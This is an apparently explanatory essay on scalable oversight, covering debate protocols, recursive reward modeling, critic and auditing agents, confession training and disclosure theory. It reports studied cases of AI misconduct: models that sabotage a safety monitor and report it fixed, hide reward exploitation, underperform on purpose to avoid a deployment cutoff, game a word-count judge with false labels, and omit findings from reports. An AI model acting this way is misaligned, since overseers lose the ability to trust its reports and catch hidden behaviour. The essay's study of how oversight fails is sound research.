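The judge in the theorem is a fixed procedure that checks Alice's addition and the last number. It doesn't consider why Bob sent the debate to numbers 13 to 16 rather than 1 to 8. If Bob had picked halves at random, he would have reached the one number Alice lied about only one time in 16, and the judge would have declared Alice the winner the rest of the time. A win for Alice is conclusive evidence for her count if Bob plays perfectly and almost no evidence if he picks at random, but the judge gives the same verdict in both cases.

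The proof deals with selection once, by showing that a claim that survives a perfect opponent must be true. The judge needs to meet only one of the four requirements for a rational overseer, updating correctly on content, and only for the last small claim. Because Bob plays perfectly, the judge doesn't need to know how Alice chose her evidence or what else she could have shown.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little such a judge needs to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge looks up that step and its two inputs. For a computation with a million steps, this takes about 23 bits, 20 for Bob's pointer and three for the values. The paper proves that, for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads need only grow with the logarithm of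 the problem's size. The result again assumes all-powerful debaters. If Bob misses the error and points to a correct step, the judge finds nothing wrong and accepts a false answer.

Human judges need instructions that serve as H. In the 2019 OpenAI work described in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. Under this assumption, anything both debaters accept is true, and a debater caught in a lie should lose. The assumption may be false, but they argue that this doesn't matter at the optimum, because if a judge who follows it prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy, then honesty is the best strategy. They had not worked out how the assumption would affect training actual models.

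Under the same instructions, if a debate ends early because nobody has an objection left to contest, the judge should assume that there was no other obvious objection the judge would have accepted. This assumption is reasonable only if the opponent could find such objections and wanted to raise them.

These rules differ from ordinary weighing of evidence. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose for a single exposed flaw, even if their other arguments hold, because this lets a short debate settle a large question. They worry that a human judge may still believe a debater's convincing argument after the opponent exposes a flaw in a weaker one.

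### A judge trained on random pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a small neural network to name the digit from a few nonzero pixels chosen at random, then used it as the judge without training it further. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal and could not falsify the pixels' values. They planned each move by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game, using the judge itself to evaluate the outcomes.

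| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy after debate, liar free to change the false answer | Accuracy after debate, liar names the false answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

This judge treats the pixels it is shown as a random sample, because it was trained only on random pixels. Its success shows that two opposed parties can select evidence more useful than a random sample of the same size, even when the judge does not account for the selection. Irving and colleagues did not train the judge together with the debaters because that would have required the true answers during the game, and debate is supposed to work without them.

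Part of the improvement in the last column comes from narrowing the question. Once the liar has named a digit, the judge compares only two digits, and the honest debater can look for pixels that rule out that lie. When the liar can change the answer, the judge chooses among all ten digits, as it does with random pixels, so comparing those two conditions is fairer. The gain over random pixels is then 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. The experiment had no condition in which the liar alone chose the pixels, so it doesn't measure how badly unopposed selection would have misled the judge.

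The lies that succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink. An honest debater therefore could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. A debater can correct an opponent's misleading selection only with evidence that the rules let it present.

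### Small truths and a false conclusion

Checking one small claim works for prime counting because if the total is false, at least one part must be false. In other problems, the whole can be misleading even when every part is acceptable. Irving and colleagues give the example of simulating a random process. If the question is what typically happens in 100 coin flips, Alice could present a run of 100 heads. A judge who examines one flip would find nothing wrong, because any single flip can come up heads. Bob could point to the total number of heads here, but Irving and colleagues doubt that there is always a statistic that exposes a misleading sample, and they left the problem open.

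Barnes and colleagues saw something similar in debates between people about physics puzzles. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) explains that the early rules gave no good reply to the honest debater, who had to challenge one of the claims even though none was false.

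To address this, they added a question to every round, asking which answer the round's claims support. The honest debater can then challenge the inference drawn from those claims, and so contest selective presentation within the game. But the judge now has to decide what a set of true statements implies, which is harder than checking whether one of them is true.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

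To play perfectly, Bob also needs unlimited computing power, which no real debater has. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that neither side could locate even though both knew the conclusion was false.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number that is extremely hard to factor. A fast test shows it is not prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which.

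A debater can defend any false claim F by picking a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then arguing for "A" and for "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but neither side knows which, because neither knows whether A is true. The debater can split each of them again in a similar way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 small claims, and exactly one is false.

A long sound argument and an obfuscated one look nearly the same to the judge, because every step the judge checks in the sound argument is right, and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. In both cases one debater says that nobody has shown a mistake, and the other says that there must be one somewhere. The judge therefore has to work out whether the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one, which the theorem had made unnecessary. In the RSA example, the honest debater might persuade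 the judge that the proof behind the fast test is easy to check, so any mistake would have been found. An expert whose confidence comes from long practice with physics problems may have no such argument.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have realistic computing power, a judge can trust debate only on problems in a class called MA, which falls far short of PSPACE. These problems have complete proofs that are short enough to check using some random choices.

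*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) works within this limit. In its protocols, the honest debater needs little more computing time than it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing time. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. For example, if a model drafts a contract, a rater reads a small, fixed number of sentences. The protocols require the model to be able to write out its whole argument in a form that people could check if they had the time.

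The theorems also allow for inconsistent judges. They model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to each question, and in the noisy version the answers are independent random draws. The chance of each answer depends only on the question, so the model excludes a rater whose answer changes because they wonder why this sentence of the contract came up. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that shifting these chances by about one in a thousand at each of a thousand steps can add up to a large change in the final result. The theorem therefore includes a condition that limits how strongly the result responds to such shifts, and the amount of work the debate requires depends on that limit.

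### An opponent who estimates or samples

Writing out the whole argument gives up much of what made debate attractive. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to splitting claims into parts but gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true and does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and continues the debate there. She gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about the direction and loses points if she is wrong. Bob's later estimates serve as the standard for his earlier ones until the last round, when a human judges the remaining claim.

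Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob, the other debater, can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument.

Bob's probabilities have to be right, on average, for the subclaims that Alice chooses to contest, so in effect he, rather than the judge, accounts for Alice's selection when updating. He can do this because the proof fixes Alice's strategy first and then constructs Bob's by repeatedly playing Alice's strategy against itself. A human judge rarely knows a model's strategy that well. The computation that the proof allows Bob also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims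 that factor is about a billion, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

The protocol works only for arguments whose conclusions are not too sensitive to errors in their subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100.

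Alice can lose while defending a true claim if she has no stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because Bob can still defeat false claims when stability fails. An earlier version of their paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a revision dated July 2026 corrects the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with random sampling. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

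In the studies example, if Alice claims that two thirds of the studies support her when at most half do, she must have misreported at least a quarter of the ones she counts. Checking one of those at random therefore has at least a 25% chance of finding a misreported one. If she claims 50 out of 99, a single error would overturn the majority, so Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1 in ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions raise it to 95%. The full tree of arguments, with 99 studies at each split, would have 970,299 endpoints. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and Bob's strategy no longer depends on Alice's.

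Random sampling also makes face-value updating legitimate, because a known rule decides which subclaim the human sees. But Alice still chooses the list from which Bob samples. Suppose 40 of 99 studies support her claim, and she lists those 40 along with 20 of the others. Two thirds of her list supports the claim although most of the literature is against it, and sampling will never reveal the omission because every entry is accurate. Li and colleagues exclude this case by definition, because their protocol accepts a list only if correct answers to its entries settle the original question. They also require that human judgement can easily confirm this. Somebody therefore has to notice the 39 missing studies, which again requires knowing what evidence could have existed.

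Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgements to find a flaw reliably. They note that all earlier theory of debate treats human judgement this way, so further progress would require assuming more about how people judge.

### Human error as a premise

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sketched one for a model that is trained by debate and then does research inside an AI company. They compare debate with M, an imaginary procedure that would take far too much computation to run. M explores every argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each path. The safety case holds only if debate reaches nearly the same answers as M and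 M's answers are mostly true.

M's answers depend on its judges' verdicts, so the sketch lists good human input as a premise. This means that people's systematic errors are small and that the simulated judge imitates people closely. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, but not errors from shared biases. The sketch's other premises include a solution to obfuscated arguments and evidence that the models have not avoided strategies that training would have rewarded.

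They suggest measuring judges' errors in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers, but the results may not carry over to subjects where nobody can. They also don't know what level of error would be low enough. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

The sketch includes selective presentation among the ways the case could fail. Over a long period, the model could make subtly misleading statements that are not technically false, and the reward signal might not catch them. Buhl and colleagues propose resetting the model's datacentre between tasks, which would make such statements harder to coordinate over time but would not help a judge recognise one.

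In UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving proposes a partial remedy for systematic human error. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may then replace the human answer with his own on up to that share of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any errors within that limit. To stop Bob from changing his choices when it suits him, a saved copy of him decides which answers to replace, and the protocol tests the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't replace too many.

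But ε has to refer to a particular set of questions. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters might steer most debates toward that 1%, and the judge would then usually be wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't protect against this, which is another form of selection, now of the questions that reach the judge. Developers can observe which questions come up in debates between trained models, but they would still have to assume an error rate for those questions.

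A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. Irving replied that larger or more expert teams could provide better answers for comparison, or that developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little. He admitted that the second option was not great, since it sets the limit by usefulness instead of safety. The commenter also worried that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few answers that matter to the case, and Alice might then win only when she could prove her claim without the judge's help.

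*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect errors to cluster in this way. Optimising AI systems for human approval leaves mistakes concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. *automated alignment is harder than you think*, the online post of the same work, warns that debate and recursive reward modeling may both fail because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten studies that share one dataset may provide little more evidence than one study, but a judge who checks them one at a time would find ten sound results.

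## Helpers that choose what to report in recursive reward modeling and auditing

In debate, the opponent has a reason to look for what the other side left out. Recursive reward modeling relies instead on helpers, AI models that check parts of the work and tell the overseer what they find. In the training sequence Leike and colleagues describe, people train a first agent, A₁, by rating its work themselves. A₁ then helps them rate the work of a more capable agent, A₂, which helps them rate A₃. A helper might summarise a large amount of data, solve part of a problem or interpret the new agent's internal workings. At each level, people do a smaller share of the evaluation and leave more of the detail to helpers they have come to trust.

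The scheme assumes that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy" and that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Leike and colleagues compare the second assumption to finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, which can take a computer exponentially long, while checking one is quick. They accept that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, so they propose asking for an explanation too, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

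The second assumption mainly concerns one of the four requirements for a rational overseer, the calculation, because helpers turn one hard judgement into several easier ones. The first assumption helps with the content of the evidence, since a helper that has learned what people want can recognise the findings that matter to them. Neither covers how a helper chooses what to report. Leike and colleagues address what evidence could have existed only by asking that the division of the evaluation be "exhaustive", because training may push any aspect that nobody assesses in an undesirable direction. They propose that one agent divide up the evaluation and another look for aspects the division omits. But even an exhaustive division doesn't guarantee that the helpers' reports on each aspect are complete.

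### How a finding goes missing

Suppose an AI agent writes a 200-page report concluding that a new battery is safe in hot conditions. One helper reviews the test data, a second reviews the statistical analysis, and a third checks whether the conclusions follow. Each writes a short note, and another model combines the notes into a one-page summary for the person who rates the report.

An appendix shows that the agent ran 60 tests but analysed only 46. It excluded the 14 hottest tests, and the battery overheated in nine of them. The data helper notices the exclusions, but its note has room for only three points, and it uses them to report three unit errors, which a person can easily confirm. The analysis helper finds the statistics for the 46 tests correct, and the conclusions helper finds that the conclusions follow from the statistics. The person then reads that the data contain three minor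 errors, the analysis is correct and the conclusions follow from it. Each statement is true and each topic has an entry, so the summary looks complete. An agent looking for missing topics would not object either, because the test data are on the list.

The data helper can leave exclusions out of its notes without intending to conceal anything. People rate its notes during training, and a rater who hasn't seen the exclusions cannot mark a note down for omitting them. This is the partial-view problem of RLHF, applied to the helper instead of the agent it helps evaluate. When the battery report then gets a high rating, the agent that wrote it learns that it can exclude awkward tests without penalty.

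Small losses at each level add up. Suppose 30% of such reports contain a serious flaw. A helper notices 90% of these flaws and includes 90% of the ones it notices in its note, and the combining model keeps 90% of those. The person then learns of the flaw in 0.9³ = 73% of cases. If the helpers never invent flaws, a report with a clean summary still has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. Someone who assumes the summary includes everything the helpers noticed would put the chance at 4%. If the helper writes down only half of the serious flaws it notices, the actual chance rises to 20%, but that person's estimate stays at 4%.

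Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow from one level to the next. They suggest that ensembles of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, might reduce these errors. They also expect that the agents could share parameters or even be copies of one another. If so, several helpers may omit the same kind of finding.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tests whether judging a critique is easier than judging the original work, and whether judging a critique of that critique is easier still. Experiments with human and AI evaluators gave some support to this pattern. In the battery example, though, a reviewer could easily confirm that the data helper's three points are right and still learn nothing about the excluded tests. There is still little evidence on whole hierarchies of helpers, though researchers know more about single helpers.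 *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank recursive reward modeling against debate for agents in real use.

### Critics that point out flaws

The simplest helper is a critic, a model that points out flaws in a piece of work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an early one at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They asked people to find flaws in summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text. Some people also saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by its own estimate of their helpfulness. When the summary contained a planted flaw, people found it 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without. About the same share of their criticisms were valid with help (71%) as without (73%), so the critic did not make them noticeably more gullible.

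Most of the model's critiques pointed to something the summary had left out. The critic could find these omissions because it had the original text. For the battery report, the equivalent critic would compare each helper's note with the report itself, because a critic that saw only the notes would find nothing missing.

Saunders and colleagues also measured whether the model could recognise flaws that it failed to state. They compared two ways of choosing between two of the model's answers to the same question. In the first, the model estimated which answer was less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, and people judged how serious the criticisms were. For summaries, the first method picked better answers, and this advantage did not shrink as models got larger. The first method also did better on a type of logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading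 comprehension.

This gap is not evidence that the critic deliberately withheld criticism, since it was trained to imitate human critiques and nothing rewarded it for withholding them. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may also have recognised the writing style of people whose summaries tended to be worse, which would give it a reason to doubt a summary but no specific flaw to name. Whatever the cause, the overseer can't conclude from the absence of a critique that the model detected no problem.

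Newer models show a similar gap in their own reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning and found that the models could recover and answer correctly without ever mentioning the mistake, so someone reading the reasoning would see no sign that the model had detected it.

Saunders and colleagues also doubt that evaluation is always easier than doing the task. Judging a plan to solve climate change may require answering complex economic questions, which may depend on predicting the effects of climate change. Splitting the evaluation into smaller questions then leads back to one as hard as the original.

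A critic must also decide how sure to be before it reports a flaw. If it reports every suspicion, it misses fewer flaws but raises more false alarms. A clean review from such a critic is good evidence that the work has no flaws, but it is much weaker evidence if the critic reports only the flaws it is sure of. An overseer who doesn't know the critic's threshold can't tell which kind of clean review it has received.

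The trade-off varies between systems. *PRISM* (2026) compares AI systems that review scientific papers with human reviewers. One system, Reviewer2, found 64% of the critical flaws in a pooled list, compared with 31% for individual human reviews. About 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 raised were invented, compared with about 16% for another system, CycleReviewer. Both rates of invention are lower bounds, because the model that checked the flaws tended not to reject them.

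Even a critic that invents nothing selects which flaws to report. According to *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), the latest models, unlike earlier ones, take most of their criticisms of a paper from its appendix. An AI model traced each criticism to its section, so some attributions may be wrong. This habit of focusing on the appendix would help with the battery report, whose appendix lists the excluded tests. But an author who judged where a paper is weak by counting criticisms would spend too much time on the appendix.

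### AI agents that audit other models

An auditor has to search more widely than a critic, because the flaw could appear in any conversation the model might have. Researchers test auditors with games in which one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to conceal that it was exploiting flaws in its reward. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective.

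Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three AI agents that take over parts of this work. The first has an open-ended brief to investigate a model. In 13% of runs, it won the game that Marks and colleagues set, and it often fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. This may be an overestimate, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent.

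The second agent builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher names in advance, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but it did so by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for such audits. Researchers give it "seeds", plain-language instructions for situations to try. An auditor model plays the users and software tools in a conversation with the target model. A judge model then scores each transcript for traits such as deception and flags the most concerning ones for people. In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards and has since handed its development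 to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, whose *Inspect Petri* now offers more than 170 seeds. Users can run all or some of them.

Before a person reads a Petri transcript, someone has chosen the seeds, the auditor model has decided how to follow them, and the judge model has ranked the results. Each choice can hide a behaviour even if everything the reader sees is true. For example, if a developer ran 40 of the seeds and published accurate scores, readers would still need to know which 40 were used.

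### Transcripts, scores and summaries

Anthropic researchers have tested how much the form of the final report matters. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to hide it. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of the three emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem fixed. The researchers added two harmless models and ran Petri on all five. Each audit produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds.

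The automated auditor's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Yet the auditor had almost always flagged the sabotage in its scores and summaries of individual transcripts. The overall report left out those findings, and they had little effect on the averages. For example, if ten of 2,100 transcripts score 10 and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04, compared with 2 for a model whose transcripts all score 2. A human auditor who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours.

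This is the battery example in practice. The evidence was lost between the transcripts and the report, although nobody designed the summary to hide anything. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the harmless models in their game misbehaved unusually often, which helped obscure the sabotage. The automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. The saboteurs also didn't try to avoid detection, so the human auditor may not succeed against models that do.

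A selected summary can also change where an auditor looks next. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri with 106 seeds on each model in AuditBench, their collection of models with hidden behaviours. They kept the 50 transcripts that scored highest for concerning and bizarre behaviour, then gave the summaries to an investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could also read the full transcripts. The agent had ten guesses at each hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 30.9% of runs with this material and in 35.5% without it.

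Petri's material did help with some behaviours. The agent identified models that deferred to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But for models that withheld information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 runs to 37. In runs where the agent read the summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as in runs without Petri. In half of those runs, it pursued ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised by itself. Petri's default seeds at the time mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, and this heavily influenced what the transcripts contained. The agent would have done better to treat the summaries as covering one area and keep exploring others.

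Selection does not explain every failure. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Some tools helped more than the summaries did. The most successful tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Results also depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 22% on the hardest type of model to 51% on the easiest.

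### What a clean report is worth

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an auditor reports either the behaviour or nothing. If it never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the behaviour is there despite a clean report:

P(hidden | clean) = 0.2 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8]

Here d is the chance that the auditor finds the behaviour if it exists. The table uses success rates from AuditBench as values of d. The agents in that experiment always had to guess, so the table treats ten wrong guesses as a clean report.

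| Auditor and behaviour | Chance of finding it (d) | P(hidden) after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| No extra tools, withholding information to protect animals | 94% | 1.5% |
| Best tool, all behaviours | 58% | 9.5% |
| No extra tools, all behaviours | 35.5% | 14% |
| No extra tools, opposing AI regulation (one type of model) | 6% | 19% |

The first and last rows describe the same agent with the same tools, but its clean report nearly rules out one behaviour and barely changes the odds of the other. An overseer who reads only "no concerning behaviour found" cannot tell which row applies. They would also need to know which situations the auditor tried, how many conversations it held and how often it finds similar behaviours when researchers plant them in models.

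An auditor may also be unable to test for some harmful behaviour. *ANCHOR* (2026) argues that when an audit requires the auditor to pose as a malicious user, existing auditor models either refuse or fail to draw out the harmful behaviour, so estimates of catastrophic risk are too optimistic. If the report listed the refusals, the overseer could at least set those cases aside. The target model can also distort the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour in the Petri pilot, but Anthropic warned that the model's habit of speculating about whether it was being tested made comparisons harder.

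Selection matters much less once an auditor has found something, as with a solution to a logical formula. A transcript of a model disabling a safety monitor proves that the model can do this, and the number of attempts only affects how common the overseer should think the behaviour is. Anthropic similarly says that Petri's individual findings remain informative even where its average scores are crude.

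Full records don't guarantee detection either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave auditors complete records of experiments, some of which a researcher had sabotaged. Human auditors fully identified the sabotage 17% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so 32% of the time.

### Training models to confess

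Another approach is to ask the model that did the work to report on it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it cheated.

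Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect this to produce honesty even though the reward model can be fooled. Suppose the reward model accepts a false denial half the time. If it accepts an honest admission more often than that, admitting the truth earns more reward on average. It should accept honest admissions more often because a model that cheated on a test can show exactly how it did so, and checking one specific admission is easier than searching the whole answer for problems.

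OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge often accepted the labels. The same judge scored the confessions, but they still became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly every failure.

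In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model had nothing to confess. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI attributes almost all these failures to confess to ambiguous instructions or to mistakes the model had not noticed. But the tests gave the model a reason to misbehave in its main answer and no reward for hiding the misbehaviour afterwards, so they are weak evidence about how a model would behave if it had a reason to conceal something.

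Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, it was more likely after training to admit that it had failed an objective, whereas before it had more often said it was unsure. The opposite happened in one test, where the model was told that a score above 50% would stop its deployment, which gave it a reason to get answers wrong on purpose. After training, the model often admitted to giving wrong answers but left out the reason, which was to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline.

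The argument that honesty is easier is also weaker for omissions than for lies, because the reward model can penalise an omission only if it can identify what the confession left out. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead places the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the model writes its main answer. This keeps training for honesty from affecting the model's ordinary work, but somebody still has to judge whether the reports are complete.

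Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly about what people ask but not about what they did not know to ask. The agent that wrote the battery report could list "analyse the selected tests correctly" among its objectives and truthfully mark it as met. Unless the list also includes "justify every excluded test", the confession can be accurate without mentioning the 14 hottest tests.

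## When silence reveals bad news and when it does not

A confession that never mentions the 14 hottest battery tests gives the overseer nothing to check. The overseer might still reason that a model with good results from those tests would have shown them. Under certain conditions, this inference leaves a sender with nothing to gain from hiding anything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves this for a salesman and a buyer. He credits Sanford Grossman, who also published on the subject in 1981, with essentially the same argument.

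### How silence unravels

Suppose the quality of a model's work is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The model has access to this number and can either prove it, with a score the overseer can check, or stay silent. The overseer tries to estimate the number accurately, while the model tries to make the estimate as high as possible.

If every model stayed silent, the overseer's best estimate would be 0.5. That can't last:

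1. Models with quality above 0.5 do better by proving it, so they disclose.
2. Silence now comes only from models below 0.5, whose average is 0.25. The overseer lowers the estimate for silent models to 0.25.
3. Models between 0.25 and 0.5 now do better by disclosing, and the estimate after silence falls to 0.125.
4. Each further step halves the range. After ten steps, only about one model in a thousand stays silent.

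This unravelling stops only when no model with quality above zero stays silent. If all models below some quality t stayed silent, the overseer would estimate their quality at t ÷ 2, and a model just below t could raise that estimate to almost t by proving its quality.

Milgrom's proof is more general and doesn't go step by step. It allows the salesman to give vague reports, such as "meets or exceeds the standard", as long as they are true. The salesman can always get an estimate equal to the product's true value by revealing everything, so in equilibrium no estimate is too low. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so none can be too high either. The fact that rational estimates are right on average also explained why RLHF could not reward a model for misleading a rater who knew its policy.

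The argument depends on the buyer responding sensibly to every report. Otherwise there is another stable outcome, in which the buyer ignores all reports, so the salesman has no reason to make informative ones. Milgrom excludes this outcome by requiring the buyer to act on any relevant information the salesman provides.

For an overseer, the result depends on six conditions:

- The overseer knows that the model has the evidence.
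- The model can show the evidence at no cost.
- The model cannot fake it.
- The overseer knows that the model wants a high estimate.
- The overseer knows what the model could have shown, and treats silence as bad news.
- The overseer has time to take in everything the model could show.

Milgrom points out that the game in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An overseer who asks a model whether it has listed all its checks usually cannot verify the answer.

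### Evidence that may not exist

Ronald Dye (1985) dropped the first condition. Suppose a model has evidence of its quality with probability p, and the overseer cannot tell a model with no evidence from one that is hiding it. Silence then comes from two groups: models without evidence, whose average quality is 0.5, and models with evidence of a quality below some threshold t. A model exactly at the threshold gets the same estimate whether it discloses or not, so t equals the average quality of all silent models:

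t = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × (t ÷ 2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

The solution is t = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] ÷ p.

| Chance that the model has evidence (p) | Models withhold evidence of quality below | Share of silent models that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |

Even a 1% chance that the evidence doesn't exist lets the worst 9% of models hide theirs. When the chance is 50%, a model with quality 0.1 can stay silent and the overseer will estimate its quality at 0.41. Models that really have no evidence have an average quality of 0.5, but they also get an estimate of 0.41 because other models conceal their evidence.

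An overseer is in this position when a coding agent reports no security test, because the agent may have failed the test or never run it. A complete log of the agent's commands would show which happened and so restore the first condition. No such log exists for a critic that reports no flaws, because nobody records what the critic noticed but left out.

### Costs, fakes and unknown aims

If proving its quality lowers a model's payoff by c, then at the threshold quality t, the payoff from disclosure, t − c, equals the payoff from silence, t ÷ 2, so t = 2c. When c is 0.1, every model below 0.2 stays silent, and when c is 0.5, no model discloses. In oversight, c can reflect a rater's impatience, as with the long NumPy output in Lang and colleagues' example.

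When some senders can fake evidence, honest senders' evidence becomes less convincing. Suppose one model in ten can fake any score without detection, and that these fakers have an average quality of 0.5. If they all claimed a perfect score, the overseer would heavily discount perfect scores, so they spread their claims over a range of high scores instead. In equilibrium, an overseer who knows how common faking is values every score above 0.76 at 0.76, so an honest model with a true score of 0.95 cannot prove it. This matters for agents' reports on their own work, where Zhang and colleagues found many more false claims than concealed facts. Unravelling can work only on the parts of a report that the overseer can check, such as a test that anyone can rerun.

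The overseer also has to know whether the model's goal is to raise or lower the estimate. Suppose half of all models aim to raise it and half aim to lower it. The first group hides low scores and the second hides high scores. These effects cancel out, so the estimate after silence stays at 0.5, and half of all models stay silent.

Models can have reasons to look worse than they are. In one test by Barak and colleagues, a score above 50% would have stopped the model's deployment. Recchia and colleagues would ideally keep a debate judge from knowing which answer the model favours. This protects the judge from prejudice, but it also leaves the judge no basis for inferring anything from what the model omits.

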